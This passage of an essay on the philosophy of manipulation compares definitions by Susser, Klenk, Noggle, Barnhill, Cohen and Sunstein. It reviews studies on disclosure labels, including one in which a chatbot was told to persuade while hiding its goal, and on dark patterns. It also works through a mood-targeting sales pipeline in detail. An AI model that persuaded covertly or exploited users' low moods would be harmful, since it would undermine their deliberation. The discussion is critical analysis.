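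This complicates the idea that people could "easily become aware" of an influence. A careful reader could find the label in seconds, so in one sense the advertising is not hidden. But hardly anyone finds it, because people who open a news site assume they are reading news. The part of the test about usually reliable assumptions works better here. A publisher who relies on that assumption and puts the label where few will look is hiding the fact that the article is advertising.

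### Warnings about targeted messages

In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when people learn that a political advertisement matches their personality. They ran three studies, with 666, 432 and 669 participants, all of whom had scored high or low on the personality trait of openness to experience. Each participant rated 15 political advertisements that had run on Facebook in the UK. Ten matched the participant's level of openness, and five of those came with a pop-up warning that the participant had to close. In the later two studies, the warning described the advertisement as "written in a style tailored to appeal to you".

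The matched advertisements seemed slightly more persuasive than the unmatched ones, and the warning hardly changed that. On a five-point scale, the averages in the first study were 2.47 for unmatched advertisements, 2.68 for matched ones and 2.66 for matched ones with a warning. The warning had its largest effect in the third study, where it lowered the average for matched advertisements from 2.84 to 2.76, while unmatched ones averaged 2.65. Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warnings made no practical difference.

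Their title makes a weaker claim, which the evidence supports better. They treated any change smaller than about 0.13 points as negligible, but matching itself added only 0.15 to 0.22 points in their statistical models. The third study's results are compatible with the warning having removed up to two thirds of that advantage. Participants rated how persuasive the advertisements seemed, which may differ from how far their views changed. Some may have taken the warning as a recommendation, since it told them that the content suited them. The instructions had also told everyone about the warnings, so participants may have been on their guard even when no pop-up appeared.

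Another approach is to help people spot the targeting themselves. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* found that people got better at spotting targeted advertisements after learning about their own personality. As Carrella and colleagues note, the study measured only detection, so it doesn't show whether people who spotted a targeted advertisement were less influenced by it.

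### Labels on messages written by AI

Labeling a message as AI-written reveals its source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by about 10 percentage points on average. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the AI label did not make the messages less persuasive.

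In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested disclosing a chatbot's purpose separately from disclosing that its content was AI-generated. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss one of 60 policy issues with a chatbot instructed to change their minds using facts and evidence, without revealing that goal. One group saw no label, another saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

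| What participants learned | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| That it was AI-generated, and what its instructions were | 6.3 points |

The AI label probably failed because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had talked to an AI chatbot. The instructions did contain new information, and participants who had read them argued back more in their own minds and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also wrote slightly more messages than the people who saw no label, so they had not just given up on the conversation.

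This is the best evidence here that awareness can weaken an influence. It also suggests that so many labels have no effect because they disclose who or what produced a message but not what it is meant to do. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so their experiment cannot show which mattered. Learning that a chatbot has been told to hide its aim is a good reason to distrust it, whatever the aim is. They also chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Participants had to exchange at least two rounds of messages, whereas some people outside an experiment would have read the instructions and left.

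### When people know and choose the same

Suppose a cafeteria puts up a sign saying that it keeps the fruit at the front so that people will eat more of it, and fruit sales stay the same. One customer reads the sign, agrees with the idea and takes an apple. Another reads it and would rather have had cake, but takes the apple out of habit before she has really thought about it. Both purchases look the same in the sales figures, yet the first customer's choice is clearly her own, even though the sign did not change what she did. So if disclosing an influence leaves its effect unchanged, that alone does not show that people's choices were not their own.

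A smaller effect is also ambiguous, because people who dislike being steered may reject something they would otherwise have wanted. For example, some participants who read the chatbot's instructions may have dismissed sound arguments because they distrusted the campaign behind them. The average effect can also stay the same because disclosure makes some people resist and others comply.

A harder case for the 2019 account is someone who knows about an influence but cannot correct for it. A buyer who has read about anchoring may realise that the seller named a high price to raise her offer. She tries to allow for this but does not know how far the number has shifted her estimate. The influence is no longer hidden, so on the 2019 account she has not been manipulated. But it is odd to say that she has been persuaded, because she does not regard the seller's number as a reason to pay more. Knowing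 about an influence gives people more control when they can set it aside, as with a planted article or a secret sponsor, than when it shifts their judgement by an unknown amount.

To find out whether disclosure restores control, researchers would have to check that participants understood it, ask them to explain their choices and let them change their minds freely. Some have asked how participants felt. Michaelsen reports that people who knew about a default felt about as autonomous and as satisfied with their choices as those who did not. In two other experiments, people who learned about a default only afterwards thought worse of whoever had set it, which fits the claim that people feel played when they discover manipulation. But feeling in control is weak evidence of being in control, because someone who doesn't know she is being steered will feel that way too.

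## Manipulation in plain view and rival definitions

Several philosophers think that people routinely manipulate others who see exactly what is being done to them. This would be impossible if manipulation were hidden influence.

In a story the philosopher Anne Barnhill published in 2014, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. Over a weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In an earlier draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill argued that Janice could know exactly what her father was doing, and how, and still give in out of guilt. In that draft Janice was going to Brazil and Mike's real objection was the cost, so he was hiding his motive even if his method was visible. The New York version is harder for Susser and colleagues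 to answer because Mike means what he says.

Moti Gorin describes a nastier case. Adams and Wilson are competing for a promotion. Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and Adams sets out to make her relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, all without hiding his aim. After a very stressful event, Wilson starts drinking again, misses work and loses the promotion.

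Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, adds a case from online advertising. Zaire advises companies on social media marketing and is an expert in targeting. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is getting them and tries to ignore them. She had not planned to have children, but she begins to have doubts.

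Rudinow had already described an open case in 1978, which Barnhill retells. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game when his wife tries to seduce him. He accuses her of doing it to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. Nothing is hidden from him now, yet if he stays, many people would say she manipulated him.

### Coerced, or moved by bad reasons

Susser and colleagues deny that guilt trips like Mike's and temptations like Adams's are manipulation. They argue that someone who knows another person is using her guilt or cravings to influence her still makes her own decision. If she cannot resist, the other person has coerced her. If she can resist but doesn't, she has simply acted on bad reasons.

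Suppose Wilson really cannot resist. She still has an acceptable alternative, staying sober, so by Wood's description Adams has not coerced her. Rudinow's description, in terms of irresistible incentives, fits better. But a coerced person gives in because she sees that her other options are worse, whereas Wilson can see that staying sober is better. Adams has interfered with her ability to act on that judgement, which sounds more like manipulation, as Susser and colleagues describe it, than coercion.

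Now suppose that she could have resisted. Saying that she acted on bad reasons suggests that she thought she had a reason to drink, but she may have drunk while believing that she should not. Philosophers call this akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. Susser and colleagues would say that the choice was still hers, as they do of the woman tempted with martinis. But most manipulated people also make the final choice themselves.

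The other cases don't fit the two options well either. Zaire does not regard an advertisement for a pram as a reason to have a child. Janice may have acted on a good reason, her parents' fear, but given it too much weight because her father kept pressing.

If open influence that a person can resist is persuasion, then Adams persuaded Wilson to drink. Susser and colleagues can still condemn Adams, because wrecking a colleague's recovery is cruel whatever one calls it, but it is harder for them to explain why his method was wrong as well as his aim.

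A defender might reply that something is still hidden from Zaire, because she cannot observe how much the advertisements have moved her feelings. Klenk anticipates this reply and answers with a wartime case by Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promise good treatment to African American soldiers who defect. The Black soldiers know that the promise is false, but the white soldiers cannot be sure what their comrades believe. Distrust spreads, and the Americans withdraw the Black units. This example is weaker than Zaire's because the scheme depends on the white soldiers not knowing whether the Black soldiers believe the promise, and because the propagandists changed the Americans' situation, much as Rudinow's malingerer changed the clinic's.

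Wilson and Zaire are still hard cases for the 2019 account because, like the buyer who knows about anchoring, they understand the influence but cannot simply set it aside. Susser and colleagues could extend their definition to include influences that a person knows about but cannot correct for. Hiddenness would then no longer be a necessary condition for manipulation.

### If discovery cancels manipulation

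Klenk's second argument, which doesn't depend on intuitions about guilt trips, uses the example of a car salesman who tells a buyer to imagine what his colleagues will think when they see him in a more expensive model. If manipulation must be hidden, the salesman has manipulated the buyer if the buyer misses the appeal to his pride and buys the car, but not if the buyer spots it, even though the salesman did exactly the same thing in both cases.

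Klenk objects that whether someone manipulates should depend on what the manipulator does, not on how alert or lucky the victim is. He adds that if people can prevent manipulation by noticing it, they plausibly have a duty to notice it, and victims would be partly to blame. Governments might also conclude that they should educate the public, which is often politically easier than restraining companies.

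These objections are weaker than they look. A liar deceives only the people who believe him, and nobody thinks this makes deception depend on the wrong person. Being able to notice something also doesn't create a duty to notice it. Someone who could have caught a pickpocket but failed to notice him has done nothing wrong. And a government that defines manipulation as hidden influence can still forbid people to hide their influence.

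More troublingly, the 2019 account could let a company clear itself of manipulation by publishing a notice. When Carrella and colleagues warned people that political advertisements matched their personality, the advertisements seemed about as persuasive as before. If the warning told people enough, then on the 2019 account the campaign was no longer manipulating them, even though its effect had hardly changed.

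Klenk agrees that defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence would remove the objections about the victim's alertness and blame. He rejects this definition because Susser and colleagues say outright that manipulation has to succeed, and because it would weaken the claim that the growth of hidden influence online is a sign of manipulation. The first reason concerns only what Susser and colleagues wrote. The second is only a minor problem, because companies that hide more of their influence are usually trying to hide it.

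Susser and colleagues do not need to change their definition this much, because they judge companies by whether their practices are manipulative. A salesman's practice is manipulative if he should expect most buyers to miss what he is doing, even if one buyer sees through it. An investigator can therefore call the practice manipulative without asking how alert each customer was. This answers most of the argument from discovery, but it does not help with Mike or Adams, who never tried to hide anything.

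### Separating open manipulation from coercion

Klenk thinks that dropping the requirement of hiddenness creates a new problem. If Janice sees what her father is doing and willingly cancels, it is hard to say what he did wrong. If she cancels unwillingly, he seems to have coerced her. The requirement avoided this difficulty because coercion is open. Klenk responds by defining manipulation so broadly that coercion may be one form of it. Coercion would then differ from the other forms in using force and taking away more of the victim's agency.

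A narrower solution is to go back to defining coercion by the alternatives a person has left. Janice can fly to New York and put up with feeling guilty, which is unpleasant but acceptable. Someone facing a gunman has no acceptable alternative to handing over her money. Klenk's dilemma arises only if coercion is defined by how much agency a person loses, so a philosopher who defines it by alternatives can accept that some manipulation is open and still distinguish it from coercion.

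### Influence that is indifferent to reasons

Klenk's own definition has two conditions. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and uses some method to bring that about. He also disregards whether the method reveals any reasons that person may have for doing so. In 2022 Klenk called this careless influence.

The second condition concerns the method, not the goal. A parent who tricks a small child into going to bed may be sure the child has good reason to sleep. But she didn't choose the trick to show him that reason, so she is manipulating him. Klenk accepts this result because he uses the word "manipulation" neutrally and suspects that manipulating young children is often permissible.

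To apply the definition, an investigator has to ask what would have happened otherwise. One of Klenk's examples is Headspace, a meditation app that sends its users reminders. The designers are not manipulating anyone if they chose the reminders to show people why they might want to be mindful, but they are if they would have sent them even if they didn't do this, because reminders keep people using the app.

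In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaced "careless" with "indifferent", because readers had pictured manipulators as lazy when many of them plan carefully. He also restated the definition in terms of functions instead of intentions. YouTube's recommendation system functions to influence viewers, and the aim of showing them reasons to watch does not explain which videos it selects. Klenk therefore counts it as manipulative, whatever its designers intended. This is an advantage over the 2019 account, which requires an intention to hide the influence.

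The definition's disadvantage is that it covers a great deal. Klenk concedes that it makes many ordinary sales manipulative, and in 2024 he said a key challenge was to avoid classing AI systems as manipulative too broadly. Using an example from Gorin, he also counts as manipulative a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she has worked out that good arguments win elections. The job interview example he used against the pressure scale may also count against his own view. An applicant who wears a suit only because it works, without caring whether it tells the interviewer anything, seems to meet both of his conditions.

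### Faulty states of mind and mistakes

Other philosophers define manipulation by what it does to the target's thinking. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle compared a person's beliefs, desires and emotions to levers, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. A manipulator tries to move a lever away from its ideal setting. Someone who vividly describes starving children so that a friend will give their suffering its proper weight is influencing the friend's emotions but not manipulating her.

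Under Noggle's 1996 test, whether someone is manipulating depends on his own ideals, just as whether he is lying depends on what he believes to be true. Mike is therefore manipulating Janice in the draft of Barnhill's story, where he thinks her guilt is excessive, but not in the published version, where he sincerely thinks she ought to feel that guilty.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, takes this feature to an extreme by imagining Egon, who is convinced that the ideal state for other people is whatever serves him. Egon lies, flatters and plays on people's feelings, but he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so it seems he can never manipulate anybody. The published version of Barnhill's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, no longer mentions the manipulator's ideals.

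Barnhill also thought that Noggle's definition was too broad. In one of her invented examples, an adviser tells a president that tough policies will get him re-elected. This makes the president more selfish than he should be, but it isn't manipulation, because the adviser has only informed him. In another, a vice-president manipulates the president into approving the same policies by flattering his image of himself as a tough man. Barnhill therefore required that the influence make the person fall short of the ideals in a way that is typically against that person's self-interest, or likely to be so in the circumstances. She also excluded lying and intimidation, and admitted that readers might find these exceptions ad hoc.

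Barnhill's approach explains some cases that hiddenness does not. She argues that a homeowner who bakes cookies before showing her house to buyers is manipulating them, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window is not manipulating anyone. The smell is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie but a poor reason to buy a house. On the 2019 account, whether the homeowner is manipulating the buyers would depend on how easily they could work out why the house smelled so good.

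A guilt trip can create a faulty emotion, but nagging need not create any faulty state of mind. A parent who is nagged into buying a phone may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. To account for such cases, Noggle argues in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, or against their own better judgment. Trickery and pressure would then both involve mistakes, either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice. In his 2025 book, *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that operates by introducing a mistake.

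This explains Wilson's relapse naturally, but it works less well for people who give in sensibly. A parent may decide that a quiet week is worth buying a phone for, and the patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with his doctor may be right that the trade is worthwhile. Noggle would have to say that nobody manipulated them, or identify a mistake they made. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he grants that it remains to be seen whether his claim about akrasia will convince people, and notes that Cohen has challenged it.

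Massimo Renzo's account, also from 2025, is close to Noggle's. Renzo defines manipulation as intentionally interfering with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. Suppose a man gets his sister to see a doctor about a real illness by making her ashamed of how she looks. She does the right thing, but on Renzo's account he may still have manipulated her, because shame about her looks is the wrong reason. The encyclopedia objects that "reasons" can mean several things, such as what would actually benefit a person or what makes sense given her beliefs, and that the account is hard to assess until Renzo says which he means.

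### Definitions without a sharp boundary

Barnhill joked in her draft that when her audience produced seventeen counterexamples, she would fall back on the view that nobody can define manipulation exactly. Felicia Ackerman had proposed this view in 1995, and Cohen has since developed it in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). He calls manipulation a cluster concept, meaning that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. The metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism connects these cases.

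Cohen lists features that make the metaphor more apt. The influencer may intend to work the person like a machine, get into her head, exploit her weaknesses or keep his influence from being transparent. The influence may also have effects she doesn't want, or differ from what people expect in that situation. No feature is essential, so an open influence can still be manipulation, though hiding it makes it more manipulative. Two people can therefore agree on every feature of a case and still disagree about whether it is manipulation, which is an obvious drawback, although Cohen would say that this is how the word works.

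Sunstein accepts the vagueness because he is proposing a legal right against manipulation and thinks an approximate definition is enough to identify the forms that governments should regulate. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), he suggests that manipulation is influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. "Respect" is about as vague as the "sufficiently" of his earlier definition, but it fits better with the fact that many harmless influences, such as a friend's smile, do not engage deliberation at all.

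Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. In *Manipulation: A Debate*, De Marco and Davies introduced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen, scheduled for September 2026, and planned to publish comments on it from four more philosophers in March 2027. Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying what bothers people about an influence and asking whether that feature is objectionable. In many of the online cases that feature is concealment, so the 2019 account can remain useful for judging them even if, as the open cases suggest, it does not cover everything that people call manipulation.

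### Three influences compared

The definitions lead to different verdicts in fairly simple cases. The first case below is Mike's guilt trip in the New York version. In the second, a seller's system shows a teenager an advertisement for a diet product because she has just posted something unhappy, and the seller hides from her that the advertisement was timed this way. In the third, a manufacturer publishes an accurate advertisement for smoke alarms that looks like a news report. Some verdicts are the theorists' own, and the others come from applying their definitions.

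| Definition | Open guilt trip | Advertisement secretly timed to low mood | True but disguised advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | Yes, if Mike only wants her to stay | Yes, if the system selects for sales | Depends on why the manufacturer chose it |
| Mistake (Noggle) | Only if Janice makes a mistake | Only if her mood leads her into a mistake | Only if taking it for news affects her choice |
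| Cluster concept (Cohen) | To some degree | Clearly | To some degree |
| Disrespect for deliberation (Sunstein) | Probably | Yes | Probably |

On the 2019 account, Mike is not manipulating Janice, because she knows what he is doing. Klenk says he is, but this assumes that Mike would have made the same remarks whether or not they showed her a reason to stay. If a father repeats himself because he wants his daughter to take her parents' fear seriously, he is trying to show her a reason, however clumsily. For Noggle, the answer depends on whether Janice's guilt was excessive or she cancelled against her better judgement. Cohen can point to the pressure on a weak spot, but the influence is transparent and not very surprising between a parent and a child. Sunstein would probably object that Mike is wearing Janice down instead of helping her think.

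The definitions agree most closely about the diet advertisement. Noggle's is the exception, because a teenager who would have wanted the product just as much on a good day has not made a new mistake. Susser and colleagues could call the timing a manipulative practice even if it did not affect her decision. Their definition would be harder to apply than Klenk's if software had learned to pick unhappy moments without anyone meaning to hide this from users.

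The smoke alarm advertisement contains nothing false about smoke alarms, and readers may have good reasons to buy one. Susser and colleagues would still call it manipulation, because the manufacturer hides its role by relying on readers' assumption that news reports are not advertisements. Noggle can treat that assumption as a mistake, but it has to contribute to the purchase, so a reader who would have bought the alarm after seeing the same facts in an ordinary advertisement was not manipulated. For Cohen, the disguise counts towards manipulation, while the accurate facts make the reader look less like a mechanism. On Sunstein's definition, readers can think about those facts but not about who selected them.

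On Klenk's account, the manufacturer's advertisement is manipulative if the manufacturer would have used a catchy tune instead had tunes sold more alarms, even though every fact in the advertisement is true and useful. Suppose a fire safety charity publishes the same disguised report, and chooses it only because it shows people why they need an alarm. The charity is manipulating its readers on the 2019 account but not on Klenk's.

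## How online systems find and exploit weaknesses

The disguised smoke alarm advertisement works on anyone who trusts a news site, so the manufacturer doesn't need to know anything about individual readers, but the seller of the diet product has to know when a particular teenager is feeling low. Online systems make that kind of information easy to collect and use.

### Kinds of vulnerability

Susser and colleagues sort vulnerabilities by where they come from. Everyone is vulnerable because bodies get tired, hungry and ill. Other vulnerabilities come from a person's position in society, such as being poor or facing discrimination over gender or sexuality. The rest come from an individual's history, personality, habits or circumstances. Dana, the repair shop owner who tried to cancel her subscription, is tired at midnight, as anybody would be. She runs a small business that could not easily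 absorb a fine, and she worries about tax inspections more than most owners do.

A billboard can exploit a bias that nearly everyone shares, such as anchoring, but exploiting Dana's worry about inspections requires data about her or about people who behave like her.

A person's social position can also make her individual weaknesses easier to find. Susser and colleagues point out that many American communities of colour live under closer surveillance than white communities do. More information is therefore available about their members' particular fears and habits. A lender could end up exploiting these people disproportionately without looking at anyone's race.

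Who is most at risk depends partly on what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, less intellectually sophisticated people are especially vulnerable if manipulation is trickery, while people in financial or emotional desperation are especially vulnerable if it is pressure. Some tactics also create new weaknesses. Gaslighting, for example, makes people doubt their own judgement, so they become easier to manipulate again.

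Social disadvantage can shape people's choices without anyone manipulating them. Susser and colleagues give the example of girls who give up on a technical education because people tell them women are better suited to other careers. They distinguish this from online manipulation, which targets individuals and usually has easily identified beneficiaries.

### Why targeting makes manipulation worse

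Manipulation does not have to be targeted, as the smoke alarm advertisement shows. But the more closely it is targeted, the more it worries Susser and colleagues, because an influence fitted to someone's particular weakness is more likely to work.

Targeting also makes an influence harder for other people to criticise. Anyone who passes a billboard can complain about it, but a journalist or a worried parent may never see an advertisement shown only to unhappy people at night.

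Fitting a message to a person's situation is not always objectionable. In their companion article, Susser and colleagues see little to worry about in a banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website, where visitors are already looking for such help. But they would condemn a psychiatrist who showed his advertisements only to people he suspected of depression, at the times of day when they probably felt worst. He might well be able to help these people, but the objection is that he secretly picks the moment when they are least able to think his offer over.

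### When a nudge becomes a hypernudge

According to Susser and colleagues, a nudge is manipulative if it is hidden and exploits a vulnerability. Nutrition labels meet neither condition, because their purpose is obvious and they help shoppers compare foods instead of exploiting a bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a label can still steer people through its choice of facts, for instance towards thinking about health instead of taste.

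Minnesota's message that 90% of its citizens pay their taxes is a harder case. Its purpose may have been hidden, but it could have exploited a bias in some readers while informing others. It exploited a bias in readers who paid merely because people tend to copy one another. But if a reader had been cheating because he believed that everyone else did and that only fools paid in full, the message corrected a mistake that was relevant to his decision.

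This test for nudges is narrower than the same article's general definition of manipulation, which requires only hidden influence. Suppose a shop secretly adds a ten-second delay to purchases after midnight to give impulsive customers time to reconsider. The delay is manipulation under the general definition but not under the test for nudges, because it works against a weakness instead of exploiting one. The two can be reconciled if exploiting a weakness is, like targeting, a common means of manipulation but not a requirement.

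Most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend work the same way on everyone, whereas Yeung's hypernudges keep adapting to the individual. A system can find a weakness that a person has never noticed in herself by using data from millions of other people to detect when those who behave like her tend to give in.

Susser and colleagues describe hypernudges as hidden and as exploiting individual weaknesses, which makes them much harder to resist. But a nudge can be personalised and updated without being hidden or exploiting a weakness. When traffic builds up, for example, a navigation app uses a driver's position and data from thousands of other drivers to suggest a new route, and the driver knows why the suggestion has appeared.

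### What dark patterns do to choices

Dark patterns are often cruder than hypernudges, since a website can show the same misleading button to every visitor, and their effects are easier to measure. According to *Dark Patterns and Consumer Protection Law for App Makers* (2026), Arunesh Mathur and colleagues searched 11,000 shopping websites and found 1,818 dark patterns of 15 types. They judged 183 of the sites deceptive. They also found 22 outside suppliers offering shops ready-made dark patterns.

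In the classic experiment, described in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered Americans an identity theft protection plan and varied the screens on which people could accept or refuse it. Participants believed that their own money was at stake. The researchers never charged anyone and explained the deception afterwards, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns*.

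Strahilevitz later presented the results to California's privacy regulator, the CPPA (2022). Without dark patterns, 11% of participants accepted the plan. Mild dark patterns raised this to 26%, and aggressive ones to 42%. Some participants quit before the end. Counting them as refusals lowers the figures to 25% and 37%, which implies that about one in eight people in the aggressive group quit. A company that wants to keep its customers might therefore prefer the mild version. That version was particularly effective on less educated participants, so even a design that is the same for everyone can affect people in a weaker social position most.

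These were survey participants deciding about a product they had not sought out. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) studied choices made in conditions closer to everyday life. They recruited Americans to install a browser extension that replaced websites' cookie banners, the notices where visitors accept or refuse tracking. The extension showed six designs at random and carried out people's choices where technically possible. Participants first visited a set of assigned websites, then browsed as usual for a week.

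When the banner was neutral, participants accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% in their own browsing. Moving the "reject all" option behind an extra click reduced rejections by 17.8% on the assigned sites and by 9.4% in their own browsing. Putting "accept all" at the top of the list raised acceptance by 3.8% at most, and greying out the other buttons raised it by less than 2%.

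Farronato and colleagues' design, which they describe as "hiding" the reject option, mostly obstructs people. Someone who wants to refuse can do so in the settings, which takes a click and a few seconds. The option is hidden in the 2019 sense only from users who don't realise that the settings contain it. Users can see the order and colour of the buttons, but they may not notice that the layout is swaying them.

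The effect of closing the banner without choosing is much better hidden. In ordinary browsing, closing it was the second most common response, after accepting everything. Of the participants, 52.2% thought that closing the banner meant refusing cookies, but most American websites treat it as acceptance. On the 2019 account, a company that deliberately relies on this misunderstanding is manipulating its visitors.

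Other dark patterns can also be either hidden or open. A trick question, worded so that "yes" means "no", hides what the user is agreeing to. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription hides the charge if the renewal appears only in small print. A company that announces the renewal clearly but accepts cancellations only by telephone is obstructing its customers openly. *A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) defines dark patterns as designs that work "covertly or overtly".

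The design that changed people's choices most in the cookie experiment was visible to users, so an investigator who looked only for hidden influence would have missed it. In a later version of the study, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2026) conclude that friction matters more than users' own preferences. Learning about a dark pattern does not remove friction, because a user who understands why refusing takes an extra click still has to make it. This may partly explain why a later study by Strahilevitz, Marshini Chetty and Matthew Kugler gives little reason to hope that consumers can protect themselves. The University of Chicago Department of Computer Science reported that study in *Designed to Deceive*, under a headline to the effect that knowledge isn't enough.

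### From recorded behaviour to a timed message

Cookie banners also help supply the data for more personal kinds of influence. Calo calls it "disclosure ratcheting" when a company nudges people into revealing more than they meant to and then uses what they reveal to design better nudges.

Suppose an online shop sells heavy blankets meant to help people sleep. Using ordinary methods, it begins by recording behaviour, such as which pages people visit, when they visit, how long they stay and which advertisements they click. It can add data from elsewhere. Susser and colleagues mention card payments in physical shops, number-plate cameras, and facial recognition in public places.

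The shop's software then estimates how likely each user is to be unhappy, which it cannot observe directly. It uses data on people whose mood is already known, perhaps from a questionnaire, to find behaviour that distinguishes the unhappy ones, such as long sessions after midnight. It then checks for that behaviour in other users. Other systems use the same method to infer lasting traits, such as personality from Facebook likes. The estimates can be profitable even if they are wrong about many individuals.

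Next the shop tests its messages. In an A/B test, the software divides users at random between two versions of an advertisement and compares how many people buy. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference in sales must come from the advertisement. The software can also compare the versions separately for different kinds of user to find which version works better on each.

The system then delivers the winning message when the user is most likely to respond, perhaps as a notification at one in the morning. In a chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, edited by Jongepier and Klenk, Jiahong Chen and Lucas Miotto discuss real-time profiling, which means collecting information about a person's present state to influence what she does next. They call the resulting wrong "psychological hijacking" and argue that it also leaves people more exposed to other wrongs.

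Finally, the software records whether the user bought a blanket and uses either result to improve its estimates for the next round. It may keep showing the less successful version to a few people in case their responses change.

Users see very little of this. Susser and colleagues compare digital devices to glasses, which the wearer looks through and forgets about. A person checking her messages is thinking about her friends rather than the software that selects what appears between the messages.

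### What mood targeting is worth

Suppose the shop has 10,000 users, 1,000 of them in a low mood. Its neutral advertisement describes the blanket and gives the price, and 1% of the people who see it buy one, whatever their mood. Its distress advertisement reads "Feeling alone tonight?" This puts some people off, so only 0.8% of users who are not in a low mood buy a blanket after seeing it, but 3% of those in a low mood do.

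| Advertisement | Sales to the 9,000 others | Sales to the 1,000 in a low mood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral for everyone | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Distress for everyone | 72 | 30 | 102 |
| Distress for low mood, neutral for the rest | 90 | 30 | 120 |

Without information about mood, the distress advertisement wins only two extra sales, a difference that is hard to detect with an ordinary A/B test. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the shop would have to show each version to nearly four million people. Within the low-mood group, where the rates are 1% and 3%, fewer than 800 people per version would be enough.

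With information about mood, sales rise by a fifth, from 100 to 120. All 20 extra sales come from low-mood users, whose purchases triple from 10 to 30. These users are a tenth of the audience, and their share of buyers rises from a tenth to a quarter.

The software does not have to be very good at recognising low mood. Suppose it correctly flags 700 of the 1,000 users in a low mood and wrongly flags 900 others. More than half of the flagged users are then not in a low mood, yet the shop still makes about 112 sales. Targeting raises the chance of a sale by 2 percentage points for a user in a low mood and lowers it by 0.2 points for any other user. It is therefore profitable as long as more than one flagged user in eleven is in a low mood. Since one user in ten is in a low mood overall, almost any signal that beats guessing will make money.

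These numbers do not prove that the shop exploited anyone. The extra sales did depend on the combination of the buyers' mood and the message, because unhappy people were no keener than others when they saw the neutral advertisement. This counts against the explanation that unhappy people sleep badly and so have more use for a heavy blanket. The shop could learn more by checking how many of these buyers returned their blankets, or by asking them a few weeks later whether they were glad to have them. On the 2019 account, the targeting would be manipulative if the shop deliberately hid from buyers why the advertisement had appeared that night, even if every buyer was delighted with the blanket.

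### If nobody intended it

Now suppose that nobody at the shop decides to look for unhappy people. The managers give the software 50 advertisements and hundreds of signals about each user, none of them labelled "mood", and tell it only to maximise sales. The software finds that one advertisement sells unusually well to people who have been scrolling for an hour after midnight, and starts showing it to them. Sales rise to 120, and nobody at the company knows why.

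The 2019 account requires someone to intend the influence to be hidden. Luguri and Strahilevitz likewise define dark patterns as interfaces whose designers "knowingly" confuse or manipulate users. Yet they also presume that dark patterns spread because companies' private A/B tests showed they were profitable. A company can act on such a result without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar algorithm and sets out several possible verdicts.

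One view is that manipulation needs no intention, as some human cases suggest. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who don't pay her enough attention. The presents make them feel guilty and are plausibly meant to, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. But Joan still has a motive, even if she doesn't recognise it, whereas software has none. In his chapter of *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Klenk instead separates being manipulated from manipulating. He argues that a person is manipulated if an injustice explains her state of mind in the right way, so technology can leave people manipulated without intending anything.

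A defender of the view that the software manipulates people could drop the requirement of intention and require instead that something selected the influence for its effect on people. The software meets this requirement, since it shows the advertisement after midnight because doing so has led people to buy. Dropping intention without replacing it would seem to make the definition too broad, since it would include the smell of bread that the wind happens to carry from a bakery. The new requirement excludes that smell because the wind would blow the same way if nobody liked bread.

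The opposite view is that no manipulation has taken place, because nobody had the necessary intention. In support, Jongepier and Klenk cite Marcia Baron's observation that it would be odd to apologise for manipulating someone by saying it was unintentional. But on this view, if two shops ran identical software with identical results, only the one whose managers had written down "target lonely people" would be manipulating anybody. Customers couldn't tell the shops apart, and managers would have a reason not to find out what their software had learned.

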